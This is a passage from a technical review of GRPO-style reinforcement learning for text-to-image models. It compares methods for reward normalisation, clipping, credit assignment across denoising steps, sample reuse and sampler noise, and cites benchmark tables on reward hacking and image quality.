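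All the runs below started from FLUX and used the same 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. UniGenBench is the team's own benchmark, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements of their prompts. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
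|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO leads on every measure, and the published examples show neither oversaturation nor darkening. The three quality scores on the right are weak evidence of this, because they also rose after training on HPS, whose images the paper describes as oversaturated.

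The row with converted scores is the most informative, because it keeps UnifiedReward's judgements and changes only their form. Wang and colleagues report that this change alone substantially reduced the dark drift, and they conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. But on UniGenBench, the conversion accounts for only 0.70 points of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point lead over ordinary UnifiedReward training. The other 5.14 points came with the new judge. Pref-GRPO's largest gains were in written text and logical reasoning, which also suggests that the new judge interpreted the prompts better.

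### What the pairwise judge must get right

Win rates discard more information about the size of a difference than dividing by the standard deviation does. If a judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.37, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, exactly as in the first table. Pref-GRPO would therefore give the same advantages to the group with trivial gaps and the group with large gaps. The paper emphasises that win rates have a larger variance than HPS scores, but normalising them removes that difference.

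Using win rates instead of raw scores reduces the effect of outliers. Take scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.35. Ordinary scaling gives advantages of −0.74, −0.57, −0.41 and +1.72, so training pushes hard towards the last image and away from the rest. Win rates reduce the last advantage to 1.34 and make the third one positive. If the last image scored so well because it exploits the reward model, this weakens the push towards it, which may be why converting UnifiedReward's scores reduced the darkening. If that image is far better than the others, the method discards useful information.

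Pairwise comparison solves this problem only if the judge orders nearly equal images correctly, or at least makes no systematic errors. If it slightly favours the darker of two otherwise equal images, the darkest in a group of such images wins all its comparisons and gets the largest advantage. In the RewardDance experiments, switching from scores to pairwise questions improved prompt match only slightly, although comparing two images may well be easier than scoring each on a consistent scale.

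Wang and colleagues tested robustness by reversing 10% of the judge's decisions at random. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the scores with the other rewards. Random reversals are easier to tolerate than a consistent bias because, on average, they turn a win rate of $w$ into $0.1+0.8w$. This preserves the order of the images, and GRPO's scaling cancels the shrinkage in the differences between their win rates. A judge that preferred the darker image in every close comparison would be a harder test.

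A judge could also output the probability that each image wins, giving 50% to each of two equal images. Near-ties would then produce similar win rates, but Pref-GRPO would still enlarge the small differences between them by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Keeping trivial differences small would require both graded judgements and removing that division.

### Groups with too little signal

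*Expand and Prune* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the opposite problem with clustered scores. It reports that most images in a group score close to the mean, so their advantages are near zero and they add little to the update, although they take as much compute to generate as the rest.

Both complaints can be true of the same group. Normalisation sets the overall size of the advantages but not how they are distributed among the images. With rewards of 20, 21.9, 22, 22, 22.1 and 24, the first and last images get advantages of −1.73 and +1.73, while the middle four get advantages between −0.09 and +0.09. Ge and colleagues also argue that the clustered advantages vanish as the whole group's spread shrinks, but that happens only when the spread becomes comparable to the small constant that prevents division by zero.

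The proposed remedy is to train on the subset of images whose rewards vary most. Training on 12 images chosen this way from 24 gave a higher PickScore than training on all 24. Pro-GRPO, the full method, saves computation by discarding images before they are finished. It starts generating 48 images. After five of the ten denoising steps, it skips ahead to a rough preview of each final image, scores the previews and keeps 24 images. It repeats this after the seventh step and keeps 12.

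On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Pro-GRPO reached a PickScore of 24.01, compared with 23.32 for Flow-GRPO, with 26% less computation. GenEval, which neither run trained on, rose from 0.696 to 0.726 with Pro-GRPO and to 0.719 with Flow-GRPO. Selecting extreme scores could speed up reward hacking, since exploiting a flaw in the reward also produces extreme scores. The GenEval results show no such harm, but GenEval checks objects and their positions and doesn't measure style. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, SuperFlow instead generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary widely and fewer for those whose rewards don't.

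Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Values in Temporal and Group Dimensions for Flow Matching Model Alignment*, observe that the spread of rewards within groups shrinks late in training, as the generator improves. While some spread remains, trivial differences in reward still produce full-sized advantages. Once all the rewards in a group are equal, the group provides no training signal, whether its images are all good or all bad.

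Their method, value-anchored group policy optimisation (VGPO), brings back the absolute reward. At each denoising step it previews the finished image, scores the preview, and adds up the present and later scores, with later ones discounted, to get a value $Q_i$. The advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\omega_i\,\frac{(1+k\,s)\,Q_i-\text{mean}(Q)}{s}=\omega_i\left(\frac{Q_i-\text{mean}(Q)}{s}+k\,Q_i\right)$$

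where $s$ is the group's standard deviation, $k$ is a constant tuned for each task, and $\omega_i$ gives more weight to steps with higher values. Written in the second form, the formula is the usual advantage plus a multiple of the absolute value. If all four images have a value of 0.9, the first term is zero and each image still gets a push of $0.9k$.

The first term stays at full size for any nonzero $s$, however small, so the added term doesn't shrink illusory advantages. A push towards every image also doesn't teach the generator which image is better. Averaged over many samples, however, the added term amounts to an ordinary policy gradient without scaling, which reflects the size of differences. If a prompt sometimes yields a group of successes and sometimes a group of failures, the successes get the larger push. If every possible image earned the same reward, the pushes would cancel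 out on average.

Shao and colleagues tested the new advantage formula on text rendering without a KL penalty. The formula raised DeQA, the image-quality score, from Flow-GRPO's 3.66 to 3.88 and text accuracy from 93% to 94%. Adding the values for individual steps brought DeQA to 3.98 and accuracy to 95%. On GenEval, full VGPO without a penalty raised DeQA from 2.77 to 3.45, while Flow-GRPO with a penalty reached 4.01. The KL penalty protected image quality better than the new advantages, although Shao and colleagues got the best results with both.

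### One scale for all groups

The simplest response to the scaling problem is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") did this for language models in 2025, while still subtracting the group's mean (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

Mathematical answers are usually scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so no gap is trivial, but dividing by the standard deviation still changes how much each question counts. Division triples the advantages if one answer in eight is right (a standard deviation of 0.33) and doubles them if half are right. Questions the model almost always or almost never solves therefore gain weight. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly three for groups of eight, and up to ten for groups of 64 to 128. For the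 tightly clustered HPS group above, the factor would be about 900, so image training without division needs some other way to set the scale.

One option is to use the standard deviation of the whole batch. Sun and colleagues do this and also raise each deviation to a power greater than one, keeping its sign. If the power is two, a gap 50 times as large counts 2,500 times as much. On FLUX, their method scored 0.67 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO in the same experiments. The method changes both the scale and the power, so this comparison doesn't show which helped. The method also relies on large gaps being reliable, and the handbag example shows that they sometimes aren't.

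The usual formula divides by the standard deviation of the group, but according to *CANDOR* (2026), the Flow-GRPO code divides by that of the batch. If the published runs used that code, their models were severely damaged without a KL penalty even though training did not use the group-level scaling that the Pref-GRPO paper gives as the cause.

*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) introduces another shared scale, the largest standard deviation found in any group:

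$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma_{\max}}$$

For the two HPS groups at the start, this method divides the score differences in both by 0.056. The second group keeps its advantages of up to 1.34, while the first group's fall to at most 0.03. The LongCat-Video paper argues that small spreads are most likely to reflect the reward model's inaccuracy, and reports that training became more robust. The drawback is that a prompt with small but real differences contributes little, and one group with unusually varied scores shrinks the advantages of all the others.

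*Geo-Align* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adopts this strategy for a model that re-renders a video from a new camera path, and credits LongCat-Video for it. But its formula is different: it divides by $\max(\sigma,\epsilon)$, the larger of the group's own standard deviation and a floor $\epsilon$. With a floor of 0.01, the first HPS group would get advantages of up to 0.15 and the second group's would not change. If $\epsilon$ is only a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, the rule is ordinary GRPO.

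### Several rewards on different scales

Scaling matters even more when training combines rewards. For example, PickScore and HPS might rank four images in opposite orders when the HPS differences are only noise.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.0 | 21.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| HPS | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.281 |
| Advantage if the scores are added first | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
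| Advantage from PickScore alone | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Advantage from HPS alone | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Sum of the two separate advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum if HPS is divided by 0.056 instead | −1.31 | −0.44 | +0.44 | +1.31 |

Adding the scores before normalising makes HPS irrelevant, because PickScore varies 500 times as much. That is the right result here, but HPS would be just as irrelevant if its differences were real. Normalising each reward separately gives both equal influence, so a meaningless HPS difference of 0.003 cancels a PickScore difference of 1.5. DanceGRPO and Geo-Align normalise separately, and so does Multi-GRPO, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. A fixed weight on each reward can adjust its overall influence, but can't distinguish prompts where the reward is informative from those where it is noise.

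Leaving out the division brings back the problem of dominance. *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learning to call software tools, with separate rewards for correct calls and correct format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of answers had the correct format, and normalising the rewards separately raised this to 81%. Without any division, it fell to 0%, although average accuracy on the calls was only about one percentage point lower than with ordinary GRPO.

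LongCat-Video's rule is a compromise because it takes the largest group standard deviation for each reward separately. In the last row of the table, HPS is divided by its spread on another prompt, where it varies widely, so it has little influence on these four images but full influence on that prompt.

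## The view that the update rule misfires on denoising steps

After GRPO gives each image an advantage, it uses that number to adjust the model at individual denoising steps. It clips the updates to limit how far one batch can move the model, and it gives every step the same credit for the final reward. Both rules come from reinforcement learning on robots and text, and critics argue that neither suits a generator that works by removing noise.

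### Lopsided clipping

Clipping ends the push towards a good image when a step's importance ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$, and the push away from a bad image when the ratio drops below $1-\varepsilon$. The two limits restrain training equally only if the ratios centre on 1. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that during Flow-GRPO training the average ratio was consistently below 1 and the spread of the ratios differed greatly between steps.

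Their explanation starts from the formula for the ratio. Let $\Delta$ be the shift in a step's mean since the snapshot, $s^2=\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|$ the variance of the step's noise, and $z$ the standard Gaussian noise that the sampler drew. The sampled point is then $\mu_{\text{old}}+sz$, and the log ratio becomes

$$\log\rho=\frac{\|sz\|^2-\|sz-\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}=\frac{\Delta\cdot z}{s}-\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

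The first term is positive when the mean has moved towards the sampled point, and over many samples it averages zero. The second term is negative whenever the mean has moved at all. The expected log ratio is therefore

$$\mathbb E[\log\rho]=-\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}$$

For the pixel in the earlier example, whose mean moved from 0.34 to 0.36, this is −0.004.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ratios for steps from good images rarely reach the upper limit, while those for steps from bad images often reach the lower one. Training then keeps pushing, unchecked, towards images it already favours. Their counts of clipped steps partly fit this account. In Flow-GRPO, many ratios fell below the lower limit at the last training step of the denoising sequence, and none exceeded the upper limit at any step.

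### A true importance ratio averages 1

The derivation is correct, but it doesn't explain why the ratios themselves average less than 1. For points drawn from the snapshot,

$$\mathbb E[\rho]=\int p_{\text{old}}(x')\,\frac{p_\theta(x')}{p_{\text{old}}(x')}\,dx'=\int p_\theta(x')\,dx'=1$$

A ratio can average exactly 1 while its logarithm averages less than 0, because a few large ratios balance many small ones.

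Language models have this negative bias too, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a difference from them. Suppose training changes a language model's probabilities for two words from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, which average 1, but their logarithms average −0.02. For any kind of distribution, the expected log ratio is minus the KL divergence between the snapshot and the current model.

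The measured ratios probably average less than 1 because the code averages the log-probability over all the numbers in the image's compressed code, where the exact formula adds them up. Suppose the squared shift is 4 times the noise variance and the code has 100 dimensions:

| | Exact ratio (log-probabilities summed) | Averaged over 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the log ratio | −2 | −0.02 |
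| Standard deviation of the log ratio | 2 | 0.02 |
| Mean ratio | 1 | about 0.98 |
| Share of ratios above 1 | 16% | 16% |

verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard*, a public implementation of the method, averages the squared shift over these dimensions when it corrects for the bias. The correction works only if the log-probabilities are averages too.

The published numbers also suggest that the log-probabilities are averaged rather than summed. Wang and colleagues report that the ratios typically stay within 0.001 of 1. If the log-probabilities were sums, such small differences would require a total shift of about a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. The bias would then be about 0.0000005, far too small to see.

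When the log ratio is averaged, a small shift in the model's predictions is enough to produce the reported pattern. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium represents a 512 × 512 image with 65,536 numbers. If training shifts the mean of each number by 1.4% of the noise's standard deviation, the log ratio averaged over all of them has a mean of −0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.00005. Flow-GRPO's clipping range is 0.0001, so about half the ratios fall below the lower limit and almost none reach the upper one.

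Averaging may also explain why Black and colleagues and later teams needed such small clipping ranges. An average log ratio of 0.0001 over 65,536 numbers corresponds to a total of 6.6, so the step has become about 700 times more probable. The clipping range therefore allows much larger changes in a step's probability than PPO's does, even though it is nominally two thousand times narrower.

The lopsidedness is real, though, and averaging doesn't cause it, since 16% of the ratios are above 1 in both columns. It happens because each ratio covers the whole image, so tiny shifts in thousands of numbers add up to a large total. In a language model, each ratio covers a single token.

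Lopsided clipping can explain only part of the damage. The last step, where the noise is smallest, was the only one at which Flow-GRPO clipped many samples. At the other steps the ratios rarely reached either limit, so the clipping range there was too wide to restrain training.

### GRPO-Guard's correction

GRPO-Guard replaces the log ratio with

$$\log\hat\rho=s\left(\log\rho+\frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2s^2}\right)=\Delta\cdot z$$

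Adding the second term removes the bias, and multiplying by $s$ removes the direct effect of the step's noise level. The result still shows whether the mean has moved towards or away from the sampled point. Wang and colleagues call this ratio normalisation. With ratio normalisation, about as many ratios exceeded the upper limit as fell below the lower one, and the clipping rate was similar across steps.

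The method also evens out how strongly each step affects the network. For the first update after sampling, the size of a step's gradient with respect to the predicted velocity is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\Delta t|\,(1-t)}{t}}$$

With steps of equal length, the factor that scales each step's gradient is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, so training gives the most weight to the steps that only refine detail. Wang and colleagues measured a roughly 20-fold difference across Flow-GRPO's actual steps. Ratio normalisation leaves a factor of $|\Delta t|$, which GRPO-Guard removes by dividing each step's loss by $|\Delta t|$. A difference of about 2.5-fold remained.

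The method was tested without a KL penalty, with Flow-GRPO as the baseline for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO as the baseline for FLUX.1-dev. The independent score averages HPS, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the original model's value, so 1.00 means no change.

| Generator and training reward | Steps | Training reward, baseline | Training reward, GRPO-Guard | Independent score, baseline | Independent score, GRPO-Guard |
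|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 1,860 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text | 480 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 1,020 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 1,260 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX, text | 540 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard has the better independent score in all five comparisons. The two methods reach nearly the same training reward in the same number of steps, so slower learning can't explain the difference. This is evidence of less reward hacking, and most other changes to the update rule lack such evidence.

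GRPO-Guard also better preserves skills that the training reward doesn't measure. Training on text rendering lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52 with Flow-GRPO, but the score was 0.65 with GRPO-Guard. Lettering gradually filled the baseline's images in that run until little else remained. With PickScore as the reward, the baseline's independent score rose, but the faces it generated became almost identical across seeds and the bodies became distorted. In a human evaluation of 100 pairs each for the GenEval and text tasks, people clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality.

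GRPO-Guard's protection varies by task, however. On Stable Diffusion's text task, it prevented nearly all the loss in the independent score, but on GenEval it prevented only about a third, and ImageReward still fell from 1.06 to 0.87. In the Flow-GRPO paper, training on GenEval with a KL penalty raised ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.03, although the prompts were different and training was longer. The penalty may protect image quality better on this task, but it slows training.

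The conference supplement to *GRPO-Guard* directly compares the two approaches on text, with a penalty weight of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard learned faster and achieved a higher independent score. GRPO-Guard still did better when the penalty was added to both methods, which suggests that the penalty and GRPO-Guard are complementary.

It is less certain that correcting the bias produced the improvement, because GRPO-Guard also uses a clipping range of 0.000002 instead of 0.0001. Only part of that reduction compensates for the new ratio's smaller scale. After adjusting for scale, and with ten equal steps, the new range is still about 4 times as tight as the old one at $t=0.1$ and 33 times as tight at $t=0.9$. GRPO-Guard also lowers the learning rate by two thirds on Stable Diffusion and one third on FLUX. A Flow-GRPO run with the same learning rate and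 an equally tight range would show how much the correction contributes.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on the text task. Correcting the mean alone considerably reduced the fall in the independent score. Equalising the spread reduced it further but slowed the rise in reward, and reweighting the gradients then recovered some of the speed. The results support their explanation, though they don't give the clipping range for each variant. They also accept that better clipping can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model, and suggest larger reward models such as RewardDance as the next step.

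### One reward for ten different decisions

The other complaint is that the update rule gives every denoising step the image's single advantage. If an image has excellent composition and one badly drawn hand, every step gets credit for the composition and blame for the hand.

In *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), He, Fu and colleagues measured how much each step can change the reward. They generated 24 images for each of 200 prompts, adding noise at only one step at a time. The spread in PickScore was greatest when the noise came in the first three steps and approached zero when it came in the last few.

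The method, developed at Tencent and Zhejiang University, uses the same procedure for training. To evaluate one step, it follows the deterministic ODE path up to that step, takes the step several times with different draws of noise, and finishes each branch with the ODE. The branches share the same past and nothing after the branching point is random, so any difference in their final rewards must come from the noise at that one step. The method also doesn't need a model trained to score half-finished images.

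A group still contains 24 images, with six branches from each of four starting noises. TempFlow-GRPO compares each image only with the others that share its starting noise, so a lucky starting noise can't raise an image's advantage.

The second part of the method multiplies each step's loss by the standard deviation of its noise. This counteracts the imbalance in gradient size, as the values for Flow-GRPO's schedule show:

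| $t$ | Relative gradient size, $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$ | Noise added by a step of 0.1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The weights have a mean of 1, so they redistribute the update between steps without changing its average weight.

Branching makes this weighting more important, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the differences between steps that branching reveals. If the noise at a step is small, the reward changes by roughly $s\,z\cdot g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the reward at that point. The standard deviation of the reward is then $s\|g\|$, and the advantage becomes

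$$\hat A=\frac{s\,z\cdot g}{s\|g\|}=\frac{z\cdot g}{\|g\|}$$

The advantages no longer reflect the noise level, so a late step whose branches look almost the same produces advantages as large as those of an early step that rearranges the whole scene. The Pref-GRPO paper describes this scaling problem, and the noise weights reduce its effect by giving late steps less influence.

On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 in about 2,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took 5,600. After 3,800 steps, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 and Flow-GRPO 0.88. Most of the gain seems to come from the noise weights, the simplest change, which alone raised the score after 1,200 steps from 0.82 to 0.92. Branching added about 0.05, and comparing images with the same starting noise added about 0.02. When FLUX was trained with HPSv3 as the reward, the full method needed 80 steps to match what Flow-GRPO achieved in 300.

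Counting training steps overstates the speedup. Branching at each of ten denoising steps requires about 4.5 times as much sampling, because the sampler has to finish every branch. He et al. report that their method matched Flow-GRPO's final performance in a third to a half of the wall-clock training time, with larger speedups at higher resolutions.

Their scores all measure rewards used in training, so they show that the generator learns faster but not whether it hacks the reward less. He and colleagues also report a smaller KL divergence from the original model than with Flow-GRPO. This is mildly encouraging, but Ye and colleagues found that videos developed noise textures while the measured divergence stayed level.

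Wang and colleagues found contrary evidence when they added TempFlow-GRPO's noise weights to Flow-GRPO on the text task. The reward rose much faster, but the independent score also began to fall much earlier. They blame the remaining factor of $|\Delta t|$, which still gives some steps more weight when step lengths differ. Their test left out branching, so it doesn't show that the full TempFlow-GRPO method would fail in the same way.

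### Noise at a single step

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, arrived at almost the same sampling procedure. Their method, G²RPO, takes 16 denoising steps and trains on the first eight, where noise changes the image most. For each of these eight steps, it follows the ODE to a common point, draws 12 noise samples there, and completes the images with the ODE. Because all 12 branches start from the same noisy image, the network needs to predict the velocity there only once for the whole group.

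G²RPO checks whether a direction is good or only looks good with one particular sampler. Zhou and colleagues noticed that finishing the same partly denoised image with fewer steps keeps its content but changes its texture, which can reverse the order of the HPS scores. They therefore finish every branch three times, using every remaining step, every second step and every third step, then calculate advantages separately for each version and add them. An image that ranks high only because of fine texture no longer does so in the coarser versions. These extra versions take up nearly half the sampling work.

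Training FLUX.1-dev under two reward settings makes the results more useful for judging reward hacking. When HPS is the only reward, the model isn't trained on CLIP score, PickScore, ImageReward or UnifiedReward, so all four can be used as independent checks. MixGRPO, a related method, adds noise at only some of the denoising steps.

| Training reward and method | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
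|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.305 | 0.388 | 0.226 | 1.04 | 3.62 |
| HPS: DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.375 | 0.228 | 1.23 | 3.55 |
| HPS: MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.358 | 0.225 | 1.27 | 3.42 |
| HPS: G²RPO | 0.385 | 0.355 | 0.229 | 1.31 | 3.49 |
| HPS and CLIP: DanceGRPO | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.227 | 1.13 | 3.57 |
| HPS and CLIP: MixGRPO | 0.363 | 0.399 | 0.230 | 1.44 | 3.66 |
| HPS and CLIP: G²RPO | 0.376 | 0.406 | 0.235 | 1.48 | 3.78 |

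When HPS is the only reward, G²RPO raises it more than DanceGRPO does, but also lowers CLIP and UnifiedReward scores further below the original model's. More precise credit assignment makes the generator better at increasing the reward, including by exploiting its flaws. ImageReward rises in every run, so it seems to favour some of the same features as HPS and does not reveal the damage.

Adding CLIP to the reward changes the results far more than the choice of method. G²RPO's HPS score falls slightly, from 0.385 to 0.376, but its UnifiedReward score rises from 3.49 to 3.78. With both rewards, G²RPO beats DanceGRPO and MixGRPO on all five measures. The results suggest that better credit assignment helps when the reward is reasonably balanced but can worsen reward hacking when it isn't.

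On UniGenBench, a broader test, the original model scored 61.6 and DanceGRPO 66.1. G²RPO scored 66.3 when it finished each image in only one way, without the coarser versions, and 69.2 when it used all three ways. The largest gains from using all three were in written text and in prompts that combine several elements. But every trained model became worse at following requested styles. The original scored 84.6 on style, one-way G²RPO 73.7, and full G²RPO 76.2, so using all three recovered only a small part of the loss. Zhou and colleagues say that the one-way method overfits the reward models' biases and produces a narrower range of pictures.

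### Other ways to divide the credit

DenseGRPO, one of several alternatives described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, predicts the finished image at every step and credits the step with the change in score. It also adds more noise at the steps where the score changes most. It reached a PickScore of 23.1 and a GenEval score of 0.74, compared with 22.5 and 0.71 for Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO scores around 0.95 on GenEval when trained on it, so the models in this comparison were probably not trained on GenEval. If so, DenseGRPO learned faster without harming the ability to follow prompts, though GenEval wouldn't detect a loss of visual quality. DenseGRPO's predictions are also least reliable at the early steps, where the input is mostly noise and the network predicts a blur.

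Like TreeGRPO, BranchGRPO splits a denoising path at chosen points, but it creates more branches where rewards vary more. Liu and colleagues report 16% better alignment than DanceGRPO with 55% less training time, and a hybrid version that is 4.7 times as fast. These figures mainly measure efficiency. PCPO reweights the steps without changing the sampling procedure, giving each step credit in proportion to the size of its policy gradient. According to the survey, it clearly outperforms methods that give every step equal credit, especially when there are many steps.

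### Learning from old images

GRPO normally discards every image after the round that produced it. This is wasteful, especially on hard prompts, where a rare success influences only one update. Reusing old images would help, but the importance ratio would then have to correct for a larger gap between the model that made an image and the model being trained.

*OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a store of successful images along with the noisy intermediate versions that led to them. The store holds at most one image per prompt, taken from the top of its group. A better image can replace it, and its recorded reward shrinks with age so that old entries are eventually replaced. When a prompt with a stored image comes up again, the generator makes one fewer image than usual, and the stored image completes the group.

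The ordinary ratio for such an image divides $p_\theta$ by $p_{\text{off}}$, the image's probability under the older model that made it. This corrects for the image having come from that older model, but clipping then depends on how far the model has moved since that version, which may be many rounds old. Zhang and colleagues found that this clipped more than 40% of the reused samples, so most of the benefit of keeping them was lost.

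OP-GRPO separates the two jobs. Clipping still uses $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$, which measures movement since the start of the current round. A single weight for the whole path then corrects for the image's age:

$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{off}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

This reduced the share of clipped samples to 11.8%.

The last denoising steps cause a further problem because they add so little noise, which is also why Flow-GRPO's clipping was concentrated there. As with the KL penalty, the same change in velocity counts 81 times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$, so a few late steps can determine the entire weight $w$. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the early part of an old path and has the current model generate the rest. Training diverged without $w$ and became unstable without this truncation.

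The method reached Flow-GRPO's final performance in 34% of the training steps, averaged over its tasks. A version with 5% reused images converged 23% faster than Flow-GRPO. Raising the share to 25% sped up learning further but risked divergence.

The way Zhang and colleagues fill the store makes it doubtful that the corrected update is unbiased, which is how they describe it. The weight $w$ is right only if a stored image is a random draw from the older model, but each stored image is the best of its group, and $w$ doesn't correct for that selection. Reusing top-scoring images could also reinforce a flaw in the reward, because if the flaw raises an image's score, that image is more likely to enter the store.

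The independent scores show no such harm. The table compares the best models from each method on the three image tasks.

| Training reward and method | Training reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval: Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 5.18 | 4.00 | 1.12 | 3.51 |
| GenEval: OP-GRPO | 0.96 | 5.17 | 3.98 | 1.13 | 3.57 |
| Text: Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 5.32 | 3.83 | 0.98 | 3.46 |
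| Text: OP-GRPO | 0.93 | 5.32 | 3.85 | 0.98 | 3.45 |
| PickScore: Flow-GRPO | 23.32 | 6.01 | 4.18 | 1.26 | 3.66 |
| PickScore: OP-GRPO | 23.64 | 6.09 | 4.23 | 1.31 | 3.72 |

The differences are small and favour neither method consistently on the GenEval and text tasks. OP-GRPO reaches about the same balance of reward and image quality in far fewer steps. It is therefore a good way to waste fewer samples, but the results give no sign that discarding images was making Flow-GRPO's pictures worse.

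## The view that noisy step-by-step sampling is the wrong thing to train on

Better clipping and credit assignment keep GRPO's basic procedure, in which the sampler adds noise during denoising, a reward model scores the result, and the update makes the sampled steps more or less probable. Some researchers think the procedure itself is at fault. Milder critics say the sampler adds the wrong amount of noise or adds it at too many steps. Others would train on finished images instead of individual denoising steps.

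### Leftover noise in the scored images

Flow-GRPO's sampler balances the noise it removes against the noise it adds only when its steps are very short. Training uses fewer, longer steps, and Wang and Yu (2025) calculate the resulting error in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*.

At any point, the network's velocity gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0=x_t-tv$, and an estimate of the noise, $\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)v$. Writing $\Delta t$ for a positive step length, an ODE step mixes the two in new proportions:

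$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0+(t-\Delta t)\,\hat x_1$$

At $t=0.4$ the mixture is 0.6 parts image and 0.4 parts noise, which is what the network saw at that time in its original training. The SDE step reduces the old noise and adds new noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0+\Big(t-\Delta t-\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)\hat x_1+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

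The old and new noise are independent, so their squares add up, and the total noise level satisfies

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=(t-\Delta t)^2+\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2\Delta t}{2t}\Big)^2$$

The schedule includes only the first term. The other two add excess noise, so at the next step the network gets a noisier image than it was trained to handle at that value of $t$. After the last step, some noise remains in the image sent to the reward model.

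Wang and Yu's remedy, Flow-CPS, borrows a rule from an older sampler called DDIM:

$$x_{t-\Delta t}=(1-t+\Delta t)\,\hat x_0+(t-\Delta t)\Big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\hat x_1+\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\eta\pi}{2}\big)\epsilon\Big]$$

The squares of the cosine and sine add up to 1, so the total is always $t-\Delta t$, whatever share of fresh noise $\eta$ sets. The table compares the two samplers for ten equal steps, with Flow-GRPO's usual $a=0.7$ and with $\eta=0.7$.

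| Step | Noise the schedule calls for | SDE, total noise | SDE, fresh noise | Flow-CPS, total noise | Flow-CPS, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 to 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Using 40 steps instead of ten would reduce the noise left at the end of the SDE path to about 0.02. With DanceGRPO's constant noise level of 0.3, the noise left after 25 equal steps is about 0.08.

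Liu and colleagues had argued that poor training samples do little harm, because GRPO compares images only within a group and all of them are equally blurred. Wang and Yu reply that grain misleads reward models that judge aesthetics, so the ranking within the group becomes unreliable. Their results fit this explanation fairly well:

| Generator and training reward | Original | Trained with SDE sampling | Trained with Flow-CPS |
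|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, PickScore | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
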